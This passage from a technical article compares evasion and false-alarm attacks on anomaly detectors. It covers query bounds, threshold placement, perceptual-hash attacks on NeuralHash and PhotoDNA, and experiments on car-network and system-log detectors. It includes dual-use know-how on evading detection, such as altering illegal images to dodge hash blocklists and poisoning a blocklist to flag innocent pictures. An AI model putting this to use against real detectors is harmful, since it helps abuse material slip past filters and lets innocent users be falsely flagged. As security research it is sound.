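Nearly all of this is at right angles to the benign input's existing error of 0.1, so the two combine by Pythagoras's theorem:

√(0.1² + 0.285²) ≈ 0.302

This is just over the threshold of 0.3. Because the noise varies from one try to the next, about half of the tries set off an alarm. Raising the noise to 0.035 per feature makes more than nine tries in ten succeed.

The same noise moves the malicious input from 2.0 to about √(2² + 0.285²), or 2.02, which is slightly further from the threshold. Only one of the 90 directions leads straight back to the subspace, and the noise in that direction is typically 0.03, but the attacker needs 1.7. Stronger noise doesn't help, because the other 89 directions then add more error.

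Over all 100 features, the noise has a typical length of 0.03 × √100 = 0.3. An attacker with imperfect knowledge therefore needs a change of about 0.3 to cause a false alarm, compared with 0.2 for an attacker with perfect knowledge. This is still less than a fifth of the change that an attacker with perfect knowledge needs for evasion. The calculation assumes that the attacker can change every feature independently, which is rarely possible with statistics computed from network traffic.

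### Learning the boundary by queries

An attacker who can't see inside a detector may still be able to send it inputs and observe which ones set off an alarm. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) works out how many such queries an attacker needs to find a change close to the smallest one that avoids an alarm. It covers detectors for which either the benign or the flagged inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The benign region is convex for a centroid detector, where it is a ball, and for a linear autoencoder, where it consists of everything within a fixed distance of a flat subspace.

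Nelson and colleagues considered only evasion, but they covered both attackers who start inside a convex region and want to leave it and attackers who start outside and want to enter. Their proofs don't depend on which side the detector flags, so swapping the labels turns the results for leaving a convex flagged region into results for causing a false alarm when the benign region is convex.

To leave the convex region with a small L1 change, the attacker picks a size C and tries changing each feature separately by C, both up and down. With D features, this takes 2D queries. If none of these inputs leaves the region, then because the region is convex, no combination of changes totaling C or less will leave it either, and the attacker tries a larger C. If one does leave, the attacker has a working attack and tries a smaller C. With 100 features, an attacker who knows that the smallest successful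 change is between 1 and 16 and wants to get within 10% of it needs five rounds, or at most 1,000 queries. A faster version of the search needs on the order of L + √L × D queries, where L is the number of rounds, and any method needs at least the larger of D and L queries to guarantee success.

So there is always a smallest L1 change for leaving a convex region that alters only one feature. The tuned elastic net attack on Kitsune altered barely more than one feature on average, as expected of a false-alarm attack if Kitsune's benign region is roughly convex, but this doesn't rule out evasion.

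For L2 the problem of leaving is much harder. Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case an attacker needs at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest change. With 100 features, that is more than 10³⁷ queries to get within 10% and about 1.3 million to get within a factor of two. The reason is that the region may come close to the attacker's starting point in just one direction out of a vast number, and each query rules out only the directions near it. Settling for a change of up to √D times the smallest, which is ten times with 100 features, brings the number back down to that of the L1 search.

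Entering a convex region requires a different method. The attacker starts with one known benign input and takes a random walk through the benign region, using queries to stay inside it. The attacker then uses points sampled from the walk to estimate the region's centre, cuts the region in two through that centre, discards the part that can't contain a small enough change, and repeats the process on the rest. Nelson and colleagues put the number of queries at about D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors, for L1, L2 and L-infinity.

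Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, later reduced the number of queries to about D² for the general problem of minimising a convex function over a convex region. Finding the benign input nearest to a malicious one is a case of this problem. Their method requires a point inside the region, the radius of a ball around that point that fits inside the region, and the radius of a larger ball that contains the whole region. An attacker can meet the last requirement by ignoring inputs too far from the malicious one to be useful. Vempala (2026), in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*, proved that a related problem, maximising a weighted sum of features over an unknown convex region, needs nearly D² queries. This doesn't settle the nearest-point problem, but it makes a general method that needs far fewer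 queries less likely.

| Measure of change | Leave the benign region (false alarm) | Enter the benign region (evasion) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | about L + √L × D | about D⁵ (Nelson and colleagues) or D² (Lee and colleagues) |
| L2 | exponential in D | about D⁵ (Nelson and colleagues) or D² (Lee and colleagues) |

The exponential figure doesn't show that false alarms are harder on ordinary detectors, because it concerns the search for a nearly minimal change in the worst possible convex region. The search can be far easier on ordinary detectors. In the noise example, the attacker came within about 50% of the smallest L2 change after two tries on average, whereas the worst-case bound for that accuracy with 100 features is about 3 trillion queries. The attacker needed so few tries because the linear autoencoder's benign region is equally narrow in all 90 directions that lead out of it, so there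 was no special direction to find. Similarly, an attacker who knows that the benign region is a ball can locate its centre from 101 points on the boundary.

An attacker can also learn about a detector by eavesdropping on the application it protects. Kloft and Laskov point out that this gives the attacker roughly the same benign data that the detector was trained on, which is enough to build a close copy of the model. For a linear autoencoder with a ten-dimensional subspace, eleven benign inputs are generally enough if they lie exactly in the subspace, and noisy data would require more. The attacker can then compute the direct route into the benign region without any queries, but evasion still takes a change of 1.7.

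Nelson and colleagues list several obstacles to using their methods in practice. The attacker may see the detector's responses only in part or with errors, and may not know all the features. The attacker must also send real objects, such as emails, and work out which ones would produce the desired feature values. An evader's failed queries also set off alarms that may alert the operator, whereas a false-alarm attacker wants alarms.

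### What the derivation leaves out

The scores in the worked examples change at a constant rate along the attacker's route, but a neural network's score is usually curved, so its rate of change may vary. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 per unit of distance below the threshold and by 10 per unit above it. With the same scores as before, a false alarm now needs a change of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and evasion needs a change of 1.7/10 = 0.17. The bound is still true, but with a single K of 10 it guarantees only that a false alarm needs a change of at least 0.02, a hundredth of the actual figure. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that such guarantees can be very loose because K is hard to estimate tightly and describes only the worst case. A curved score can also produce a benign region that isn't convex, in which case the query bounds don't apply.

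A designer can limit the problem by building a network whose score never changes by more than its input does, a limit Kitsune lacks. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) does this for anomaly detection. Its score is meant to approximate the distance to the boundary, and any successful L2 perturbation is guaranteed to be at least as large as the gap between the input's score and the threshold.

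Restrictions on valid input can also change the comparison. In the centroid example, the smallest change that evades detection moves the worm from (10, 6, 4) to about (8.45, 5.22, 3.22), but the numbers of connections opened and machines contacted must be whole. With that restriction, and with average packet size free to vary, the smallest evasive change rises from 1.90 to about 2.24. The smallest change that causes a false alarm stays at about 1.59, because (8, 6.24, 2) is valid and very close to the best point without the restriction. This restriction widens the gap between the attacks, but a different one could narrow it. The derivation also doesn't show that an altered worm can still spread or that altered benign traffic is still harmless.

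Finally, the worked example represents each class by a single input, whereas real classes are spread out. This makes "close to the benign data" ambiguous. If a defender sets the threshold at the highest score seen in training, as Kitsune does when its multiplier is 1, the threshold equals the score of the most unusual benign training input but may still be far from the score of a typical one. Suppose most benign inputs score 0.05, one scores 0.3, and typical malicious inputs score 0.4. The threshold is therefore 0.3. On a linear autoencoder, a typical benign input must change by 0.25 to cause a false alarm, while a typical malicious input must change by only slightly more than 0.1 to evade detection, even though the threshold is at the edge of the benign data.

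## Under what conditions are false alarms harder to cause?

Causing a false alarm can take a larger change than evasion even on a simple detector. It did in the last example because the threshold of 0.3 was closer to the score of a typical malicious input (0.4) than to that of a typical benign one (0.05). A threshold can be that high when it is set to keep the false-positive rate very low. False alarms can also be harder to cause when the detector flags only inputs that resemble known malicious ones, or when the attacker can't freely alter benign inputs. An experimenter whose attack algorithm searches badly may also wrongly conclude that false alarms are hard to cause.

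### A threshold past the midpoint

On a centroid detector or a linear autoencoder, the score can change by exactly the distance the input moves. If a benign input scores b, a malicious input scores m and the threshold is T, a false alarm takes a change of T − b and evasion takes a change of just over m − T. The false alarm therefore takes the larger change when

T > (b + m) / 2

In the earlier linear autoencoder example, b was 0.1 and m was 2.0, so the midpoint was 1.05. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1.5 would increase the change needed to cause a false alarm from 0.2 to 1.4 and reduce the change needed for evasion from 1.7 to 0.5.

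A defender can sometimes set the threshold above the midpoint between benign and malicious scores without missing many attacks. On Kitsune, most malicious packets in the Mirai recording score around 10 and nearly all benign ones score below 1, so the midpoint is about 5. Clements and colleagues used a threshold of 1, but they could have used 6, since accuracy hardly changed for thresholds below 7. However, defending their conclusion with a threshold above the midpoint would mean giving up their explanation for it, which is that the threshold is "much closer" to the benign data.

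For a neural network, the tipping point may not be the midpoint, because the score can change at different rates on the two sides of the threshold. If it changes by r₁ per unit of distance below the threshold and by r₂ above it, the false alarm takes the larger change when

T > (r₁m + r₂b) / (r₁ + r₂)

With the same scores of 0.1 and 2.0, the tipping point is about 1.53 if the score changes three times as fast below the threshold as above it, and about 0.58 if the reverse is true. An experimenter who knows only the scores therefore can't tell which attack needs the smaller change.

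### A very low false-positive rate

Operators have a strong reason to keep the threshold away from benign data. If a network carries a million benign inputs a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 daily false alarms, and even 0.1% produces 1,000. When the scores of benign and malicious inputs overlap, an operator can get the rate that low only by missing some malicious inputs.

Suppose the scores of each class follow a normal distribution. Benign scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and malicious scores have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The normal quantile Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a score must be to exceed a share p of the scores in its class. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645.

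If the false-positive rate is α, a share 1 − α of benign scores lies below the threshold. If the false-negative rate is β, a share 1 − β of malicious scores lies above it. So

T = μ₁ + σ₁ × Φ⁻¹(1 − α) and T = μ₂ − σ₂ × Φ⁻¹(1 − β)

Half of a normal distribution lies on each side of its mean, so the median distances to the threshold are:

- false alarm: T − μ₁ = σ₁ × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)
- evasion: μ₂ − T = σ₂ × Φ⁻¹(1 − β)

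Each distance is the spread of a class multiplied by the normal quantile of the share of that class that the detector gets right. With a benign spread of 1, three cases work out as follows:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Malicious spread | Median distance, false alarm | Median distance, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 | 3.09 | 1.645 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4 | 3.09 | 6.58 |
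| 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 | 3.09 | 4.26 |

When the spreads are equal and the detector misses 5% of malicious inputs, a typical false alarm is 1.9 times as hard to cause as a typical evasion. But if malicious scores are four times as spread out as benign ones, evasion is 2.1 times as hard as a false alarm. At these error rates, evasion becomes the harder attack once the malicious spread is more than 1.88 times the benign spread. That may be common, since malicious inputs can come from many unrelated kinds of attack. Evasion is also harder in the last row, where the classes are so far apart that the detector misses almost no malicious inputs. So with equal spreads, false alarms are harder to cause only if the false-positive rate is lower than the false-negative rate.

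Real scores often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, which strengthens the case that false alarms are harder to cause. If benign scores follow an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large, a false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 6.2 standard deviations above the median score, twice as far as with a normal distribution. The few benign inputs with very large scores raise the threshold, so an attacker has to increase an ordinary input's score by more to cause a false alarm.

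A more general result applies to inputs instead of scores. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to study image classifiers, but it holds for any detector. Take inputs that vary independently in every feature, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the detector gets a share e of them wrong, and e is less than half, then

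median L2 distance to the nearest error ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − e)

This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions that contain the same share of the inputs, the median distance to the region is greatest when the region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The derivation from scores gave an exact distance because it used a single normally distributed number for each input, and a threshold on such a number defines the simplest kind of half-space.

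A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore puts at least half of such benign inputs within 3.09σ of an alarm. The true distance may be much less, so a low false-positive rate makes a large distance possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, suppose a linear autoencoder has 100 features and a ten-dimensional subspace, and benign inputs vary around a point in the subspace with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each feature. A threshold of 0.3514 flags 0.1% of them. The median benign input scores 0.2836, so a change of about 0.068 can cause a false alarm, which is less than the upper bound of 0.093.

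Both numbers are small compared with the random variation in the inputs, which typically lie 0.3 from the central point. Ford and colleagues give a more striking example. If a detector with a flat boundary makes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original. In an image with 3,072 features, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. A deliberate change less than a twentieth of that size can therefore cause an error, even though the detector is right on 99% of the noisy copies.

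Ford and colleagues tested five image classifiers and found distances close to the upper limit, so the boundaries behaved much like flat ones. If an anomaly detector's distances were also close to the limit, for both benign and malicious inputs, comparing the two limits would be a good guide to which attack is harder. But their tests used supervised classifiers and images with artificial noise, and the features of network traffic are unlikely to vary independently or follow a normal distribution.

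### A detector that looks for known malicious inputs

A one-class detector flags whatever doesn't resemble benign data, whereas a blocklist flags only inputs that resemble an item on a list of known malicious ones. A supervised detector may behave like a blocklist if its malicious training examples all resemble one another.

Suppose a blocklist flags everything within a distance of 1 of a listed item. An exact copy of the item can evade detection by moving just over 1 in any direction. An unrelated benign input at a distance of 10 has to move 9 straight toward the item to cause a false alarm. At a distance of 20, it would have to move 19, while evasion would still take just over 1. On such a detector, separation between the classes does make false alarms harder to cause, as Clements and colleagues suggested for Kitsune.

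Online platforms find copies of known illegal images, such as child sexual abuse material, by comparing each upload's perceptual hash with a blocklist of hashes. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image. The platform flags an upload if its hash is close enough to one on the list. An attacker can evade detection by altering a known illegal image until its hash no longer matches, or cause a false alarm by altering an innocent image until its hash matches one on the list.

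In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested both false-alarm and evasion attacks on NeuralHash, which Apple designed to check photos on users' devices before they reach its iCloud service. NeuralHash uses a neural network to reduce an image to 128 numbers, computes 96 weighted sums of them and records whether each sum is positive, giving a 96-bit hash. Struppek and colleagues replaced the real blocklist with the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures. To cause false alarms, they altered each of 10,000 other images until its hash matched that of a dog picture. For evasion, they altered each of the same 10,000 images until its hash differed from the original. Both attacks followed the gradient, and pixel values ranged from −1 to 1.

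| | Forcing a match | Avoiding a match |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90.8% | 100% |
| Mean L2 change | 20.8 | 0.72 |
| Mean L-infinity change | 0.31 | 0.0044 |
| Mean number of steps | 1,190 | 5.4 |

Forcing a match took 29 times as large an L2 change as avoiding one, but it was also a more demanding task because it had to get all 96 bits right, while an evasion had to flip only one. A system that tolerated a few differing bits would make matches easier to force and harder to avoid.

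Struppek and colleagues also ran evasion attacks that had to flip more bits. The attacks always succeeded, even when they had to flip more than half, which left the altered images with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.96 (1 means identical), about the same as for the forced matches. No useful blocklist could tolerate so many differences, since the hashes of unrelated images can be expected to differ in about half their bits. In practice, then, evasion should damage images less visibly, by this measure, than forcing an exact match.

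Two older hashes, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, allow for inexact matches. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) tried both to force and to avoid matches in PhotoDNA. They counted two images as matching if their hashes were within 1,800, because the closest two of 157 different photographs were 1,809 apart. With their most successful settings, forcing a match took an average L2 change of 42.8. Avoiding one took 15.2, but they tried this on only one picture and with a different algorithm. The nearly threefold difference is therefore only a rough indication of how much harder it is to force a match.

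When Prokos and colleagues widened the match threshold to 4,000, avoiding a match with the boat picture took a change of 40.2. The defender could therefore make evasion about as hard as forcing a match had been at the narrower threshold, but widening the threshold also makes matches easier to force and flags more innocent images. The experiments in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) showed the same trade-off. Evasion generally took larger changes as the threshold widened, but it still succeeded on at least 99.9% of images, and even the narrowest threshold would have produced a very large false-positive rate.

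Studies disagree about how easy evasion is. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that, contrary to earlier work, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are significantly robust to evasion by attackers who can't see inside them. The reason forcing a match is harder is less disputed. As Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *CertPHash*, the attacker has to reach a particular hash, not just change the existing one.

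Causing a false alarm can still be quite feasible. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) points out that perceptual image hashes are particularly vulnerable to forced matches because they are designed to withstand small changes. The hash changes gradually as the image changes, so an attacker can approach the target step by step. This doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, because the smallest change to a file changes the whole hash and the attacker can't tell whether the file is closer to its target.

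### Benign inputs that the attacker can't change freely

Intruders usually control the traffic they want to hide, but someone who wants to cause a false alarm about another person's traffic may be able to influence only one or two of its features. The network's protocols also limit the values those features can take.

The centroid detector in the earlier examples had its centre at (6, 4, 2) and a threshold of 3. An attacker who could change every feature of the benign input (7, 5, 2) needed a change of 1.59 to cause a false alarm. Suppose the attacker can change only the second feature, the average packet size, and the device's protocol keeps it between 300 and 600 bytes. The highest-scoring input the attacker can produce is then (7, 6, 2), which scores √(1² + 2² + 0²), or about 2.24, so the attacker can't cause a false alarm. A worm's author can still alter the worm's traffic to evade detection.

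Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that up to 82% of the altered inputs that leading attack algorithms produced from network intrusion and phishing data broke the rules that connect features in those domains. Enforcing the rules raised the detectors' accuracy by up to 34%. These results show that constraints can make attacks in general much harder, but not that they hinder false alarms more than evasion.

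They can have the opposite effect, because an evader must also preserve the harm that an attack does. *SoK* (2023), a survey of realistic attacks on network intrusion detectors, gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that overwhelms a web server by holding many connections open. Slowloris sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. An attack algorithm might suggest three changes to the shortest and longest gaps between packets:

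| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | Valid, and still an attack |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | Valid, but harmless, because the server closes the connection |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | Impossible, because the shortest gap is longer than the longest |

An evader can use only the first, but someone who wants false alarms could send the traffic with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds and hope the detector mistakes it for Slowloris. As with other junk traffic, one could dispute whether such an alarm would be false.

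Protocol rules may also leave an attacker plenty of freedom. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes attacks on intrusion detectors that keep the malicious behaviour intact, leave certain features unchanged and obey TCP/IP, the basic rules of internet traffic. Under these restrictions, the attacker still had a "surprising amount" of room to construct altered inputs.

If a detector uses a blocklist, an attacker may be able to cause a false alarm without changing the benign input. Prokos and colleagues describe how someone could alter an illegal image until its hash matches that of an innocent picture, such as a meme that the victim is likely to share, and then get the altered image added to the blocklist. The platform would then flag the innocent picture. Because the attacker tampers with the detector's reference data, as in a causative attack, an attacker's inability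 to change other people's data protects against false alarms only if the blocklist is secure.

### An attack algorithm that searches badly

An attack algorithm can fail to find a change that works even when one exists. In the runs that Clements and colleagues labelled "availability", the saliency map attack always failed but two other algorithms always succeeded. Its failure therefore showed only that it was unsuited to the task.

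Prokos and colleagues provide a clearer example, because they tried several algorithms on the same false-alarm task. For 30 pairs of images, they attempted to make one image match the PhotoDNA hash of the other:

| Algorithm | Success rate | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Their own gradient estimation | 90% | 42.8 |
| Natural evolution strategies (another way of estimating gradients) | 63% | 38.6 |
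| Particle swarm (many candidate changes moving partly at random) | 3% | 281.7 |
| Attack on an imitation of PhotoDNA | 0% | – |

(They also state that 17 of the 30 pairs, or 57%, matched within 20,000 steps, but they don't explain why this is lower than the rates for their own method.) A researcher who had tried only the imitation would have found no false alarms and might have concluded that PhotoDNA was secure against them. The same problem affects evasion. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight neural-network hashes. Attackers who could see inside the hashes evaded a match 98.6% of the time on average, and attackers who couldn't did so 20.6% of the time.

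A poor search can also be biased against false alarms, because many attacks follow the gradient, which is close to zero at a benign input that an autoencoder copies well. Suppose a linear autoencoder uses the squared reconstruction error as its score, and an attack moves the input at each step by 0.01 times the gradient. The gradient is twice the difference between the input and its copy, so each step changes the distance between them by 2%. The detector raises an alarm when this distance reaches 0.3. A malicious input at a distance of 2.0 needs 94 steps to evade detection, while a benign input at 0.001 needs 289 steps to cause a false alarm because its early steps are so small.

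If the experimenter stops after 100 steps, every evasion from that distance succeeds and every false alarm fails, because the benign input has moved only to 0.007. Yet a false alarm needs a change of only 0.299, compared with 1.7 for evasion. Starting from a random point near the benign input, or using steps of a fixed length, would remove the bias against false alarms.

Some defences, deliberately or by accident, make gradients vanish, so attacks fail even though small changes that would succeed still exist. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences of this kind and found that none reduced the errors classifiers made on images with random noise. Adding noise is therefore a simple way to check any claim that false alarms are hard to cause. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature sets off an alarm on 1% of the copies of a benign input, at least half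 of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an alarm, even if an attack algorithm fails to find one.

A weak search may still be a realistic model of the attacker. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) criticises research that assumes an attacker who knows everything about a network's detector or can query it freely, because organisations protect detectors closely. An attacker without that knowledge or access may never find the smallest change that works, but might still cause false alarms with random noise, as in the earlier linear autoencoder example.

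To prove that a false alarm is harder to cause for a particular pair of inputs, one normal and one anomalous, an experimenter needs a change to the anomalous input that evades detection and a guarantee that no change of the same size to the normal input causes a false alarm. Ford and colleagues explain that calculating the exact distance to the nearest error is infeasible for neural networks, but a guaranteed minimum distance can be enough. Sun and colleagues obtained such a minimum for evasion through randomised smoothing, in which the detector adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times and adopts the most common decision. If at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half, get the same decision, no change with an L2 size smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can reverse it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative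 distribution function.

The same method could protect benign inputs. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the detector passed at least 99% of a benign input's noisy copies, no change smaller than 0.23 could cause a false alarm. If a change of 0.1 let an anomalous input evade the same smoothed detector, that would prove that the false alarm was harder to cause than the evasion for those two inputs. Repeated failures of a false-alarm attack can't prove this.

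## What do experiments that attack in both directions find?

Results conflict across experiments that attack the same detector in both directions. Against several detectors for car networks, evasion succeeded on at least 95% of malicious inputs in some tests, while false-alarm attacks never succeeded on more than 2% of benign inputs. Against another car-network detector, false alarms were easy to cause and evasion never worked. Against a detector of unusual system logs, both attacks succeeded nearly every time. The detectors' error rates before the attacks explain some of these differences. What the detectors had learned to flag probably explains more, though some of the attacks were too weak for a reliable comparison.

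### Five detectors for car networks

The computers that control a car's engine, brakes and lights exchange short messages, called frames, over a Controller Area Network. Each frame has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, each a number from 0 to 255. The network doesn't check who sent a frame, so an attacker who gains access can send false ones.

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, attacked five detectors that look for such frames. They used recordings of a real vehicle in six attack scenarios. One was a flood of "fuzzing" frames, and in the others the attacker sent specific false data, such as a maximum speedometer reading or a signal that the reverse lights were on.

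All five detectors are supervised, and 96.8% of the frames they were trained on were benign. They classify each frame using only its data bytes, not its identifier or timing. One is a neural network. The other four use decision trees, which classify a frame through a series of yes-or-no tests on its bytes. These four are a single tree, a random forest, extra trees (a more heavily randomised forest) and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones.

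Hossain and Moriano let each byte change by at most 1 or 5, and the larger limit is about 2% of the byte's range. They used the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version (the basic iterative method), and projected gradient descent. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so Hossain and Moriano computed the changes on a neural network and then tried the same altered frames on the trees, which is called a transfer attack.

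With projected gradient descent and a limit of 5, false-alarm attacks never succeeded more than 1.8% of the time. Evasion succeeded on 95.4% to 99.7% of malicious frames against all four tree detectors when the attacker turned the reverse lights off, and on 95.0% against the single tree when the attacker turned them on.

These rates include frames that the detector would have misjudged without an attack, so some of the rates are misleading. In the reverse-light-off scenario, the tree detectors missed about 43% of malicious frames before any attack. In a scenario with false coolant temperatures, the neural network missed all 88 malicious frames before anyone altered them. Hossain and Moriano report that evasion then succeeded on 100% of frames, which they call a complete failure to detect manipulated frames, but that figure comes from only six attacked frames. In the speedometer scenario,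 the network missed 24.5% of malicious frames before the attack and 21.3% during it, so there is no sign that the attack helped.

The reverse-light-on scenario gives better evidence because the detectors missed fewer malicious frames before the attack. The share of malicious frames missed rose from 1.8% to 95.0% for the single tree and from 11.0% to 45.5% for the neural network. Their false-alarm rates during the attack were only 1.4% and 0.4%.

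Even here, it is unclear whether the altered frames still did what the attacker wanted. Hossain and Moriano kept every byte within its valid range, but they state that they don't claim the frames kept their meaning. If changing a byte stops a false frame from switching on the reverse lights, the detector correctly lets it through. In a sixth scenario, with false correlated signals, they obtained no valid altered malicious frames, so they could report only false alarms.

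### How much the error rates predict

The neural network rarely flags anything, which by itself makes false alarms hard to cause. Before any attack, it flagged 384 of 450,554 benign test frames (0.085%) and missed 3,781 of 14,899 malicious ones (25%). If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, the earlier quantile formula gives these median distances from the threshold, in standard deviations:

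- false alarm: Φ⁻¹(0.99915) ≈ 3.14
- evasion: Φ⁻¹(0.746) ≈ 0.66

A typical benign frame's score therefore has to move 4.7 times as far as a typical malicious frame's.

The same model can predict success rates. Suppose an attack moves every score by an amount d in the direction the attacker wants, with d measured in standard deviations. Then:

- false-alarm success = 1 − Φ(3.14 − d)
- evasion success = 1 − Φ(0.66 − d)

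An attack that moves scores by 0.66 lets half of the malicious frames through but sets off an alarm on only 0.7% of the benign ones. Evasion succeeds about 75 times as often as causing a false alarm, although the attack is equally good at raising and lowering scores. A large gap in success rates is therefore weak evidence that the detector resists one kind of manipulation better than the other.

### False alarms on similar detectors

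In *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024) also attacked car-network detectors in both directions and concluded that causing false alarms was particularly effective. Their attacker, who can't see inside the detector, records normal traffic through the car's diagnostic port, adds simulated malicious frames, trains a substitute detector on both, and uses it for a transfer attack. The attacker may change only the data bytes.

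The malicious frames all came from a denial-of-service attack, which floods the network with frames whose low identifiers give them priority over legitimate ones. The attacker doesn't change the identifiers, so the altered frames should still be harmful. This makes the evasion test more convincing than one in which the harm comes from the data bytes.

Aloraini and colleagues tested two detectors on 988,871 normal and 587,521 malicious frames. One was a supervised neural network they built as a baseline. The other, MTH-IDS, first uses tree-based classifiers to check for known attacks. It then uses clustering to check the frames these classifiers don't flag for unfamiliar attacks, and two more classifiers to classify uncertain cases.

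Both detectors caught every malicious frame before the attack. During it, MTH-IDS still caught them all, but its false-positive rate rose from 22.9% to 52.3%. The baseline's false-positive rate barely changed, from 14.7% to 16.2%, but it missed all the malicious frames. (Aloraini and colleagues word this last result ambiguously, but their overall success rate of about 47% fits only if the baseline missed all or nearly all of them. That rate is for a limit of 1 on the change.)

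So the conclusion about false alarms depends on the MTH-IDS results. Assuming that frames already flagged stayed flagged, the attack caused alarms on about 38% of the normal frames that MTH-IDS had passed, but on only 1.8% of those that the baseline had passed. Hossain and Moriano cite this work as showing that attackers can reliably cause false alarms across multiple models, but on the baseline, evasion was far easier than causing false alarms.

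MTH-IDS resisted evasion partly because the test didn't let the attacker change a frame's identifier, the main feature the system's trees use to detect denial-of-service frames. When Aloraini and colleagues lifted that restriction and changed the identifier to 2, the frames got past the trees, but a later stage caught them.

### A one-class detector of system logs

*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) attacked DeepLog, a one-class detector that reads a computer system's logs. DeepLog learns from normal sessions to predict the next log entry from the ones before it. In its strict mode, it raises an alarm unless the actual entry is its top prediction. In its tolerant mode, the entry may be any of its top nine. DeepLog moves a ten-entry window along each session and flags the whole session if it flags any window.

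The test data contained 553,366 normal sessions and 15,200 abnormal ones. Orsini and colleagues queried the detector to find harmful changes. They altered up to five entries in a window and attacked either 30% or 60% of the windows in a session. Before the attack, DeepLog in its tolerant mode flagged 0.13% of normal sessions and missed 45% of abnormal ones. Even the least successful attack raised these rates to 94% and 97.4%, and several others raised both to about 100%. The false-positive rate in this mode therefore rose more than 700-fold, although Orsini and colleagues describe it as doubling.

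DeepLog's rule for combining windows helps an attacker who wants false alarms. One flagged window is enough to flag a normal session, whereas an evader has to get every window of an abnormal session past the detector. The limit on changes was also generous. If the attacker rewrites half the entries in many windows, the session may no longer be normal, and then flagging it isn't a mistake. When both attacks succeed almost every time, the results can't show which needs the smaller change. Finding out would take a series of tests with smaller limits.

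Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, propose a one-class detector for numerical data, which is closer to Kitsune's setting. They train a network f to output the negative of each normal input z, and the anomaly score is

s(z) = ‖f(z) + z‖

The network also takes a time value, which stays fixed during scoring. If one treats −f(z) as a copy of the input, the score is a reconstruction error. Li and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound on the score. The bound applies equally to raising and lowering the score, so it doesn't favour either attack.

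### The results side by side

The table gives the share of benign inputs flagged and of malicious inputs missed, before and during each attack. The figures for Hossain and Moriano are for projected gradient descent with a limit of 5. Their rates before the attack are the published error counts divided by all the frames in the scenario, but the attacks used only some of those frames, so small differences between the rates before and during an attack mean little.

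| Detector | Type | Data | Limit on the change | Benign inputs flagged | Malicious inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Moriano, single tree | Supervised | Reverse light on | 5 per byte | 0.36% → 1.4% | 1.8% → 95.0% |
| Hossain and Moriano, extra trees | Supervised | Reverse light on | 5 per byte | 0.36% → 0.3% | 1.8% → 50.3% |
| Hossain and Moriano, neural network | Supervised | Reverse light on | 5 per byte | 0.15% → 0.4% | 11.0% → 45.5% |
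| Hossain and Moriano, random forest | Supervised | Reverse light off | 5 per byte | 0.01% → under 0.1% | 43.8% → 99.7% |
| Hossain and Moriano, neural network | Supervised | Speedometer | 5 per byte | 0.05% → 0.4% | 24.5% → 21.3% |
| Hossain and Moriano, neural network | Supervised | Fuzzing | 5 per byte | 0.02% → 0.1% | 2.3% → 4.1% |
| Aloraini and colleagues, baseline | Supervised | Denial of service | 1 per byte | 14.7% → 16.2% | 0% → 100% |
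| Aloraini and colleagues, MTH-IDS | Supervised stages plus clustering | Denial of service | 1 per byte | 22.9% → 52.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Orsini and colleagues, DeepLog (strict) | One-class | System logs | 5 entries per window, 30% of windows | 31% → 99–100% | 37% → 99.9–100% |
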